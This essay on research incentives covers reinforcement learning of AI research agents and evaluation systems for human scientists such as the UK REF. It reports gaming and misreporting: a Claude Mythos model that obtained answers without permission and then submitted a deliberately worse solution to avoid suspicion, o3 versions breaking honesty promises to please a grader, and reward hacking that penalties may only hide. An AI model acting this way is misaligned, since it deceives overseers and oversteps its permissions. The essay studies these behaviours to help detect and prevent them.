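A scientist who wrote extra papers for the money has a reason to stop when the payments stop. Training has already changed the agent, so it may behave the same way after the reward has gone. *Beam Model Technical Report* includes an equation, borrowed from population genetics, that shows why. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and g how many standard deviations better those attempts score than the others. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln(π / (1 − π)), change at the rate

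dL/dt ≈ 2cgπ(1 − π)

where c is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that scores better than the alternatives has a positive g and becomes more common. One that scores worse becomes rarer. If the developer simply makes the reward indifferent to the behaviour, g is zero, and the behaviour stays as common as it was.

To remove the behaviour, the developer needs a reward that favours something else. The equation also shows how much harder this becomes the longer the developer waits. If the new reward disfavours the behaviour as strongly as the old one favoured it, reducing the behaviour from 90% of attempts to 50% takes about 13 units of time, where one unit is 1/(2c|g|). Reducing it from 99% to 50% takes about 108 units, because so few attempts do anything else that training could reinforce.

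The same calculation applies in reverse while a habit is spreading. The habit takes about 95 units to go from 1% to 10%, but only 13 to go from 10% to 50%. An auditor who sees a shortcut in 2% of attempts halfway through training should not assume it will stay rare.

*Beam Model Technical Report* found that an equation using both a behaviour's starting rate and its advantage under the reward predicted the behaviour's spread better than the starting rate alone. The starting rate was the model's rate after it had learned from example answers but before reinforcement learning. The equation's constant came from a single run but also worked for others. The equation also correctly predicted that changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour, so a developer can train a habit out by changing the reward. But it treats each behaviour separately and takes its advantage as given, and a shortcut's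 advantage may change as the agent gets better at using it.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides particular shortcuts, an agent might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that decides against faking a test result because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, but it has not hacked anything. A simple program that finds a bug in a game can hack the reward without representing it.

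Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model work, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that does what its developers intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the opposite. If the copies then behaved differently, the information about the grader was the cause.

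They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could only finish a coding task by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
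|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Højmark and colleagues also used 14 coding tests in which the documents described harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set users against developers without mentioning the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to any stated preference.

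Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained to hack rewards.

Reward-seeking could make it easier to end one habit, breaking promises. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, much as a scientist might change course when the bonus changes. But the agent's honesty would still depend on what it expected a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model is least reliable where nobody is grading it or where the grader makes mistakes. Both situations are likely in research, where often nobody will yet be able to check an agent's most valuable results.

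A reward-seeking agent can also adjust its results to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor looking for suspiciously high scores would have missed this.

These experiments have limits. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they don't show how the finished model behaves. The size of the trend varied between tests, and all the versions came from one training run. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies allows for this, but neither rate on its own shows how often the model would normally break a promise.

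*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the change seen in o3. This was a small project done during a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce reward-seeking. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, so a developer should run the test on its own agent.

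### Why varied training might encourage it

Training on many kinds of task may favour strategies that work on all of them, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* formalises this idea in a toy model of training.

Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts. If they are all on one task, a shortcut specific to that task can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 tasks, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut can be reinforced only 100 times. But a habit of considering what the grader will reward can help on every task, so it can still be reinforced 10,000 times.

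This complicates designing rewards for research agents, because varied tasks are also a standard way to prevent an agent from relying on one shortcut. But careful checking also works on many tasks, so variety can favour either checking or reward-seeking, depending on which scores better and which was more common to begin with. Checking has a better chance if the grader is usually right and can detect when an agent has checked its work.

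The argument also depends on agents carrying over what they learn from one task to another, so that an agent that learns to think about graders in coding tasks also does so when analysing medical data. *Physics of RL* suggests that some motives may also spread because they help an agent learn faster. An agent that reasons explicitly about its reward might find better strategies sooner, even if the reasoning didn't help at first.

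Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The researchers verified it on several training systems and models, but their results don't establish how much reward-seeking a particular research agent will learn. To find out, a developer could train copies of the agent with the same amount of computing, some on ten kinds of task and some on 100, and give each copy the test that Højmark and colleagues used.

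### Removing what the reward taught

Persistence is useful when an agent has learned something good. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and lasted when people tried to undermine them. A developer could try using similar training to teach a research agent to report failed experiments before training it on scores. Training on scores could still erode the habit if reporting failures lowered the reward.

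Penalising an agent for a bad habit may teach it to hide the habit instead of dropping it. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by confining the habit to one part of the model. When a monitor detected a hack, their method, GRAFT, let that attempt change only a designated set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could prevent hacks, including some the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

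GRAFT has to be in place before training starts. A developer who discovers the problem later can return to a copy of the agent saved before the reward was introduced, an option universities don't have with their staff. But going back also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. Saving copies throughout training reduces that loss, because the developer can test each one for the habit and restart from the latest copy that doesn't have it.

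## Setting the time horizon and leaving room for risky work

Rewarding results can also make researchers too cautious. Suppose an AI researcher can propose either a safe idea, which always scores 0.6, or a risky one, which scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The risky idea averages only 0.1. But if the researcher makes 128 independent risky attempts, the chance that none of them scores 1 is 0.9^128, or about one in 700,000. With nine risky attempts, the best one scores 0.61 on average, slightly better than the safe idea.

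A funder should care about the best result when it can recognise a success and easily discard the failures. In a search for a faster program, for example, people only need to use the fastest one found. The average result matters more when people will use every result, when failures do damage, or when the funder can fund only a few attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. If all 128 are variations on one idea that either works or doesn't, the chance of success is still 10%.

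Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximize its average reward. Suppose a batch contains 64 safe attempts that each score 0.6 and 64 risky ones that average 0.1. The batch average is 0.35, so each safe attempt scores 0.25 above it, while the risky attempts average 0.25 below it. A risky success gets the biggest individual boost, but there are nine failures for every success, so training makes risky attempts rarer.

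### Deadlines and delayed citations

Human researchers face a similar choice when a funder judges them over a short period. Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, studied 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers around the deadlines for national research assessments. Papers published just before a deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors. Both trends reversed abruptly after the deadline.

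*Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication*, an earlier summary of the research by Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, also describes a marked increase in output before the deadlines. Gradual changes in British science can't easily explain such sudden reversals. Groen-Xu adds in Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* that the same researchers publish more steadily in years they spend abroad.

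Some of this could be a change in timing. An author might accept a lesser journal this year instead of waiting for a better one, without changing the research. Groen-Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that deadlines probably discourage investment in quality and long-term topics. Their data are strong evidence of rushing but weaker evidence about topics, because a project that nobody started leaves no paper to count.

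Counting citations too early can also penalise unusual work. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and measured how far each one combined earlier knowledge in new ways. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most-cited 1% in their field and year. If 10 in every 1,000 comparable papers reached that group, about 14 in every 1,000 highly novel ones would. Highly novel papers were also riskier, with a 15% wider spread of citations.

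In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Wang and colleagues explain that novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited when citations were counted over less than five years. They became significantly more likely to be big hits only when the count covered at least nine years. Standard indicators typically count citations for two or three years. Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than they expected, so judging the papers by their journal would not have helped.

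These odds apply to published papers. Someone choosing a project also has to consider the chance that it will produce no paper, which is probably higher for novel work. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that highly cited papers and the work of prize winners used risky strategies more often than typical papers did, but looking at successful work likewise doesn't show how many similar risky projects failed. The paper also found that scientists avoid most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, yet take more risks than they would if they only wanted to maximise citations.

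### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised Capecchi to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway, and shared a Nobel prize for the resulting technique in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), then ask whether more tolerant funding leads to more discoveries of this kind.

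One study compared two ways of funding biologists. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and the agency is unforgiving of failure when deciding whether to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chooses "people, not projects". It usually appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. At the first review, HHMI mainly wants to see that they have started something uncertain. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and only the second decision depended noticeably on what the scientist had achieved.

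The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues excluded people without a good match in the other group, gave more weight to those who resembled the HHMI scientists, and then compared how much each group's output changed.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
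|---|---|
| All publications | +39% |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | +97% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier paper | +35% |

The increase in both successes and failures suggests that the scientists took more risks. They also changed topics more. But HHMI doesn't appoint scientists at random, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. It also gave them more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The programme combined long appointments, freedom, detailed feedback and tolerance of failure, so the study can't show which mattered most.

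For the first three years, the two groups' output was about the same. The HHMI scientists' output was higher only after four or five years, so an evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would have shown no benefit.

### Why paying for results discourages risk

Even when evaluators wait longer to judge results, researchers can still have reasons to avoid risky projects. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue that researchers will avoid risk whenever evaluators can see results but not effort. When a project fails, evaluators can't tell whether it was a reasonable risk or the researcher did very little work. If failure paid as well as success, researchers would have no financial reason to work hard. Success therefore has to pay more, which discourages them from choosing projects that are likely to fail.

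In their main example, a researcher chooses a level of risk r and a level of effort e, both between 0 and 1. The project produces a publishable finding with probability e(1 − r), and publishable findings are worth r on average. The expected value of the research is

e × r × (1 − r)

The expected value is highest, at 0.25, with full effort and r = 0.5, when half of all projects fail. But researchers in the model dislike gambling with their income. They value pay of w at √w, so doubling their pay makes them less than twice as well off.

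If a researcher's pay equals the value of each finding, the researcher will work as hard as possible and choose r = 1/3, which maximises (1 − r)√r. The expected value of the research then falls to 0.22. Gross and Bergstrom also calculate that the expected value would be about 0.20, or 19% below the maximum, if scientists collectively chose the reward rule that suits them best, as they roughly do when they decide whom to hire and honour.

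A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could get back to 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries much more. Scientists would be worse off because more of them would end up with little to show for their work.

If the funder could see effort, it could solve the problem without hurting anyone by paying 0.25 to everybody who worked hard, whatever they found. Researchers would no longer lose money when a gamble failed, so they would have no reason to avoid the best level of risk, even if the funder couldn't see how risky their projects were.

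In the model, all researchers are alike and each does a single project, whereas real researchers can balance a risky project with safer ones. Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. For the more realistic case, they rely on a numerical example. The argument explains well why caution could persist even in a well-run system, but it doesn't measure how much of science's actual caution has this cause.

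### Agents whose work is logged

AI agents seem to escape this problem. A developer can log every experiment and tell a serious attempt from an idle one. An agent also doesn't need an income, so there is less reason to protect it from a run of bad luck. The planner's solution of rewarding minor results very little and major ones a lot could be applied to agents without leaving any scientist worse off.

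Logs record activity, though, and a developer who rewards activity will get pointless experiments. Logs are more useful for finding out why an attempt failed. Wen and colleagues describe how a sound idea might score badly because the adjustments to a model during training became too large. A search guided only by scores might abandon the approach, while an agent that read the log could change the settings and try again.

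Training can make an agent cautious even if it has no dislike of risk. In the batch of 64 safe and 64 risky attempts, risky ideas became rarer only because they scored less on average. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes a similar process among laboratories. In its model, successful laboratories are more likely to give rise to new ones that work the same way, so risky work spreads only if its successes earn enough credit, whatever individual scientists prefer.

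A developer can increase the relative reward for rare successes by transforming the scores. If it raises every score to the fifth power, the safe idea earns 0.08 instead of 0.6, while the risky one still averages 0.1, so training would favour it. But this also increases the incentive to cheat. A faked score of 1 would earn 13 times as much as an honest 0.6, up from 1.7 times, so this reward needs a scorer that is very hard to fool.

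### How training narrows an agent's ideas

When Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the language-model task, the average idea improved but the best one did not. The same happened on a second task, in which an agent had to improve an algorithm that teaches a small model to solve maths problems. The original algorithm reached 48.0% accuracy. Over 40 rounds of training, the average accuracy of the agent's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed runs as zero.

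On the language-model task, two simple edits came to make up most of the agent's proposals. One changed the method for keeping the model's internal values within a steady range, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model. By the end, the number of other ideas per batch had fallen from 77 to nine. If one in a hundred of those other ideas would be a breakthrough, the chance that a batch contained at least one fell from 54% to 9%.

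Si and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this. They showed the agent its earlier attempts, rewarded it for length, and penalised ideas that resembled each other. None produced a clear gain in the first few rounds, so the team stopped the tests early. This is only weak evidence against the methods, which might have worked with more training or different settings.

Evolutionary search, which used stronger models, did much better on the maths task. It reached 69.4% after 500 ideas, while the reinforcement learning tried about 10,000. The best student in a Stanford class had reached 68.8% on the same task. The search at first split each round evenly between variations of successful ideas and completely new ones, then gradually reduced the share of new ones.

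Even so, reserving room for new ideas doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good ones. Most of the search agents soon ran out of improvements. The winning agent found its best solution in the second round, by simplifying the algorithm and tuning its settings. Of the three models Si and colleagues tried, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found that a more accurate reward made ideas less varied. They used the histories of code repositories, in which programmers record each change they make, to teach a model to propose improvements. The model first learned from changes that had worked. The researchers then trained a second model to predict how useful a change would be, and used its predictions as the reward.

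During reinforcement learning, measures of variety in the ideas' vocabulary changed by only 2 to 8%, while measures of variety in their methods changed by 18 to 29%. An auditor who checked only the wording would have missed most of the narrowing.

Zou and colleagues compared three versions of the model that supplied the reward. They asked each version which of two changes had worked better.

| Accuracy of the reward model | Share of ideas from the most common family of methods |
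|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

A plausible reason is that a more accurate model gives higher rewards more consistently to the family with the best average, so training favours that family more strongly.

Their remedy, called SPOD, reduces the advantage of families that usually score well. The corrected reward is

R′ = R − βsφ

where R is the original reward, s is the spread of rewards in the batch, and β sets the strength of the correction. The last term, φ, measures how far the family's usual reward is above or below the average family's, in standard deviations. Suppose β is 0.5 and s is 0.1. An idea that scores 0.62 in a family with φ = 1 drops to 0.57. An idea that scores 0.54 in a family with φ = −1 rises to 0.59 and overtakes it. The best idea in each family keeps its original reward, so a strong idea doesn't suffer for using a popular method.

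On a benchmark of past improvements to language-model training, the most common family of ideas made up 62% of ideas under ordinary reinforcement learning and 34% under SPOD. The chance that at least one of eight ideas used the right kind of method rose from 70% to 91%. These figures come from classifying ideas, not from carrying them out.

Zou and colleagues did implement ideas on a commercial recommendation system, where the benefit was smaller. SPOD raised the success rate from 68% to 69% when the developer tried only the top idea, and from 79% to 83% when it tried the top three. A developer that can try only one idea gains little from variety.

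### Giving agents different directions

A developer can also encourage variety by giving each agent a different starting point. Two studies at Anthropic reached different conclusions about whether this helps.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that had each received a different research direction with nine that chose their own. They sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and measured variety using Shannon entropy:

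H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents each working on a different family would give 3.2 bits, while eight on one family and one on another would give 0.5. The agents without directions quickly converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. The agents with directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

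Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), found less reason to worry about convergence. Their agents worked in teams of five to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. The same basic approach was used in 98% of the agents' methods on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and in 95% on power seeking. Giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers did not improve their results.

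The tasks could explain the difference. Researchers had already published useful ways to reduce sycophancy, and the agents began with a survey of this literature. On the weak-to-strong problem, most existing methods did poorly, so there was more to gain from trying new ones. Chen and colleagues saw agents switch approaches on two of the problems when another did better, which suggests that they weren't simply stuck.

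How specific the directions are may also matter. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a specific idea, while Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, having found during development that preparing specific ideas in advance led to much worse results. It may help to spread agents across different directions but let them work out the details, although the weak-to-strong comparison had only one team of each kind.

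In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues also let an agent pursue an idea only if another model rated it as novel enough. The results on the rewarded tests were as good or better. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A novelty requirement is worth trying when agents seem stuck, but the ideas still need to be tested to see whether they work.

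### Longer windows

Groen-Xu and colleagues suggest giving fields different assessment cycles. Groen-Xu told Queen Mary University of London that evaluations every five years may matter little in computer science but can be very disruptive in fields with longer projects. With longer cycles, however, researchers are under less pressure and may work less hard or be reluctant to abandon ambitious projects that have failed. HHMI reviews researchers leniently the first time and more strictly the second, which allows for slow starts without funding people indefinitely.

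For an agent, the time horizon is how much development and computing an idea gets before the developer scores it. Zou and colleagues give an example from recommendation systems. Changing the formula that the system optimises can raise the system's score quickly, whereas modelling each user's different interests may help less at first but could be valuable over many rounds. An agent rewarded after one short test would learn to prefer changing the formula.

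Longer tests leave less computing for other ideas. A developer that can test 128 ideas for 25 minutes each can test only about 13 for 250 minutes each. If one idea in ten succeeds, the chance of finding at least one success falls from near certainty to 75%. A longer test is worth the extra computing only if the ideas that do best in it often differ from those that do best in the short test. To check this, the developer could give long tests to a random sample of ideas, including some that did badly in the short one.

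Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained models for about 30 minutes at a time, warn that some problems may appear only when a model has worked for days. They suggest training a model to predict which ideas are worth a long test. The developer would still need to give long tests to some ideas with poor predictions, or it would never discover which good ideas the model had wrongly scored low.

### Lotteries near the funding line

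A funder that can't reliably tell which of two proposals is better can draw lots. Suppose it has 50 proposals and enough money for ten. It might fund the top six, reject the bottom 32, and choose four of the remaining 12 at random. A well-known applicant in the middle group then has the same chance as an unknown one. The funder can also estimate the effect of its funding by comparing the four winners with the eight losers, since only chance separated them. It would need many rounds to get a precise estimate.

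A lottery doesn't help proposals that never reach the middle group. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Boudreau and colleagues in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, so a bold proposal could fall into the bottom 32 and have no chance of funding. The funder could widen the lottery or set aside some of the money for proposals that divide reviewers.

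### Paying for proposals

A funder can also base payment on the proposal instead of the result, so that a researcher loses nothing when an honest attempt fails. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) tried this in *A Society of Researchers* with Research City, a population of about ten thousand AI agents.

A few hundred of the agents are principal investigators, who belong to labs and compete for computing time. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and each investigator decides whether to apply. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers whether the method could support the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether it is bold enough. The highest-ranked proposals get computing time, and each winning investigator directs a group of around a hundred agents.

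The designers also give investigators different roles. "Mavericks" propose unusual work, "followers" build on promising results, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute others' findings. A skeptic's proposal can win funding whether or not the original claim holds up.

The mayor asked labs to improve how language models are trained. In the first few rounds, they submitted about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants. One lab reported that enlarging a small trained model, instead of training a large one from scratch, gave the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, and the mayor has announced another round to settle it. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers yet.

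The boldness judge's scores were about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges' scores. Bold proposals may have been rare, or the judge may have been too harsh. Taking 12 points off every proposal would not change their ranking, but the judge does need to score bold proposals higher than safe ones. The designers should test this on pairs of proposals that differ mainly in boldness.

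Paying for proposals also creates new ways to game the system. Writing a proposal takes a scientist weeks but an agent very little time, and one small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee, a limit on proposals from each lab and a quick first screening. An agent could also learn to write persuasive proposals without having better ideas, much as a model rewarded by a citation predictor could learn to write appealing abstracts.

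Results still matter in Research City, because an investigator's reputation depends on successful projects. If the judges can see that reputation, failure again hurts the investigator's chance of funding, and early winners may keep winning. In that case, the designers would use a lottery for proposals near the funding cutoff. They haven't decided whether a well-run project with a negative result should count as a success.

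Asaria and colleagues have not compared Research City with other ways of organising agents that use the same amount of computing, so its results could be due to the number of agents and the computing they used. They plan to give the same topics and budget to agents working without institutions and to agents directed by a central planner. They also cite a smaller experiment with 16 agents, in which a network with review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than independent agents did on the same budget.

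## Adding expert judgement to the numbers

Human funders have long used expert readers much as Research City uses AI judges, because a reader can notice that a paper is trivial, which a count doesn't show. The UK has relied for 40 years on expert panels to divide research money among its universities. Universities adapted to the panels too, mostly by changing what they submitted.

### From the Research Assessment Exercise to the REF

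The University Grants Committee, which then funded British universities, ran the first national assessment in 1986. Later rounds, up to 2008, were called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), and the Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced it in 2014. Until 2001, panels gave each department a single grade, so a department just below a grade boundary could lose a lot of money over a small difference in quality. Since 2008, panels have reported what share of a department's work reached each grade, which mostly removes this problem.

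A university enters the REF subject by subject. REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities* lists 34 subjects, each with its own sub-panel of experts, under four main panels. In each subject it enters, the university submits research outputs (such as articles, books or software), case studies of how its research has affected the wider world, and statements about its research environment. The sub-panel grades outputs for originality, significance and rigour. World-leading work gets 4*, internationally excellent work gets 3*, and the lower grades are 2*, 1* and unclassified. Each of the three elements counts for a fixed share of the overall result.

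| Weight (%) | Outputs | Impact | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF 2014 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| REF 2021 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| REF 2029 | 55 | 25 | 20 |

The funding bodies had planned to give the research environment a weight of 25% in the 2029 assessment, but settled on 20% after a pilot, according to REF 2029. Sub-panels will judge the environment by its vitality and sustainability, and a separate panel will read each university's institution-wide statement.

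Each UK nation uses its own formula to convert the grades into funding. In the English formula based on REF 2021, 4* work counts four times as much as 3* work, and lower grades earn nothing. Suppose a department has 20 full-time researchers and an overall profile of 40% 4*, 40% 3* and 20% 2*. Leaving aside the extra weight for laboratory subjects, its funding is proportional to 20 × (0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1), or 40. Under the 2029 rules it would submit 50 outputs, so each would determine 1.1% of its profile. Raising one output from 3* to 4* would increase the 40 to 40.66, or by about 1.7%. Raising one from 2* to 3* would add a third as much.

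Universities have until November 2028 to submit to the next exercise, which will inform the allocation of about £2 billion a year (REF 2029, 2026). *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) explains that the panels for medicine and the physical sciences will also use citation data, as will one sub-panel in the social sciences, but the arts and humanities panels won't.

### How universities adapted

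In REF 2014, universities chose which researchers to submit, normally with four outputs each. Suppose eight members of a department produce only 3* work and two produce only 2* work. Because 2* work earns nothing, the department gets the same money whether it submits ten people or eight. But leaving out the weaker two raises its average grade from 2.8 to 3.0, which improves its place in league tables. The English funding council found that universities had submitted 67% of eligible men and 51% of eligible women. Differences in seniority and field may explain some of the gap. Wonkhe, a higher education news site, reports that the official Stern Review also found that Black, Asian and disabled staff were under-represented.

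REF 2021 therefore required universities to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research. Academics then complained that universities were moving people onto teaching-only contracts to avoid submitting them. These contracts did become more common, but growing student numbers could also have caused the increase, so it is weaker evidence of gaming than the selective submission in 2014.

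The rules also gave universities a reason to hire just before the deadline. In 2014, a university could submit the earlier papers of anyone who worked there on 31 October 2013, even for one day a week. *Academic salaries and public evaluation of university research* (De Fraja, Facchini and Gathergood, 2019) compares the salaries of UK professors with their departments' results. It finds that departments with higher and more unequal pay did better, and attributes this link to the rule that let academics take their papers to a new university. This fits the common complaint that universities were bidding for star researchers, although better departments might pay more anyway.

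The funding bodies weakened this incentive in two stages. In 2021, a researcher's old and new employers could both submit the same papers, according to meeting notes from the Linguistics Association of Great Britain (LAGB, 2018). In 2029, hiring the author after publication will no longer be enough for most outputs. The university must have employed an author for at least 12 months, at 20% of full time or more, either when the output appeared or in the two years before (REF 2029, 2025). The number of outputs now depends on average staffing over the academic years 2025/26 and 2026/27 instead of staffing on a census date, as the University of York's *The HESA return as the basis for the REF volume measure* explains.

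These changes have given departments another way to optimise their submissions. A department with 20 full-time researchers needed 50 outputs in 2021 and will need 50 again in 2029. In 2021 each person had to supply between one and five, so all 20 had to contribute. In 2029 there is no minimum, and ten people could supply all 50. A department that submits more than five outputs from one person has to explain why, and panels will consider whether its submission represents the range of its research. Wonkhe warns that the new rules encourage universities to optimise their pool of outputs, but nobody will know how far they have done so until they submit.

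Besides rushing to publish before deadlines, researchers changed what they published to suit the rules. Moed (2008), in *UK Research Assessment Exercises*, examined nearly 20 years of British papers. Before the 1992 exercise, which required total publication counts, researchers published substantially more articles. After the announcement that the 1996 exercise would shift from quantity to quality, they published more in highly cited journals. Before the 2001 exercise they shared authorship more, which made more staff look active without increasing their combined number of papers. These changes are better evidence that researchers were responding to the rules than a single trend would be, because general growth in science would not have changed direction whenever the criteria did.

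Adams and Gurney (2014) found in *Evidence for excellence* that journal articles were displacing books in social science submissions and conference papers in engineering. Under REF rules, panels must treat all types of output equally, and a long book can count as two outputs. In 2029, a university may also submit a book that a researcher published up to five years before joining it, an exception meant to stop universities from neglecting slow work. A panel can also count two heavily overlapping outputs as one, which a formula that counts papers can't do.

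Economics is the best-known case of a field that may have narrowed. Lee, Pham and Gu (2013) argue in *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* that panels favoured a small set of mainstream journals, so departments hired people who published in them and economists with other approaches lost ground. It is hard to show that the exercise caused this, since American departments also prize a few top journals and have no REF. More clearly, the number of universities submitting to the economics panel fell from 35 in 2008 to 28 in 2014 and 25 in 2021. Others could send their economists to the business panel instead. Under the 2029 guidance, universities are asked to explain why any area of their research is missing from a submission, but this does not change which journals the panel's economists admire.

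Many other complaints have not been measured. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) collects reports that evaluation makes established researchers reluctant to work with junior colleagues and leads universities to hire people with long publication lists over younger talent. Both effects are plausible, but the reports don't show how common they are.

In nearly all the measured cases, universities responded to the rules about who and what they could enter, and the panels' judgement could do little to prevent this. The same happened in Italy's assessment for 2004 to 2010. As Abramo and colleagues explain, a paper in the bottom half of world research scored 0, while a university lost 0.5 points for a missing paper. A university therefore scored higher by submitting a worthless paper than by submitting none, however carefully the panels read.

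### Do panels and citations agree?

*The Metric Tide* (2015), a review led by James Wilsdon for England's funding council, tested whether metrics gave the same results as the expert panels in REF 2014, which would have meant the UK could save a lot of reading. Analysts at the council compared the panels' grades for 149,670 outputs with 15 indicators, including citations and online mentions. For individual outputs, the correlations were weak to moderate and varied by field, and the indicators missed much of the work in the arts and humanities. The review concluded that metrics should support expert judgement but not replace it.

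In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, Traag and Waltman (2019) argued that metrics and peer review should be compared by institution rather than by paper, because the REF funds institutions. At that level, citations agreed relatively well with panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Traag and Waltman concluded that metrics might be an alternative to panels in those fields.

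Both results can be true because luck averages out. Suppose a panel's grade and a citation score each reflect the quality of a paper plus independent luck. In both scores, 1 part of the variation comes from differences between departments, 3 parts from differences between papers in the same department, and 8 parts from luck. For single papers, the correlation between the scores is 4/12, or 0.33. Averaging over 100 papers per department divides everything except the first part by 100, so the correlation becomes

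(1 + 0.03) / (1 + 0.03 + 0.08) = 0.93

Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all of a department's papers. If its researchers work in a branch of the field where people cite few papers, all its citation scores will be too low. Adding half a part of this kind of variation to the citation scores would reduce the correlation from 0.93 to 0.77. Comparing totals instead of averages, however, makes agreement look better, because a department with 200 researchers has more top-graded papers and more citations than one with 20, even if their quality is the same.

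Reviewers also disagree with each other, which explains some of the disagreement between metrics and a panel. In *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2020), Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao analysed two Italian experiments that scored the same articles by peer review and by citation indicators, and found at most weak agreement between the two on individual articles. But in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020), Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo found that indicators agreed with Italian reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

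High agreement doesn't make citations safe to use as a reward. Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues used departments' h-indexes to predict the REF 2014 results, but later reported that they had predicted neither the overall results nor which universities would move up or down. All these comparisons also come from a system in which panels decided most of the money. If citations decided it, universities would have more reason to inflate them, and the old correlation would be weak evidence about the new system. Agreement also doesn't show that either method is right, since both may reward papers for appearing in a famous journal.

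### The cost of reading

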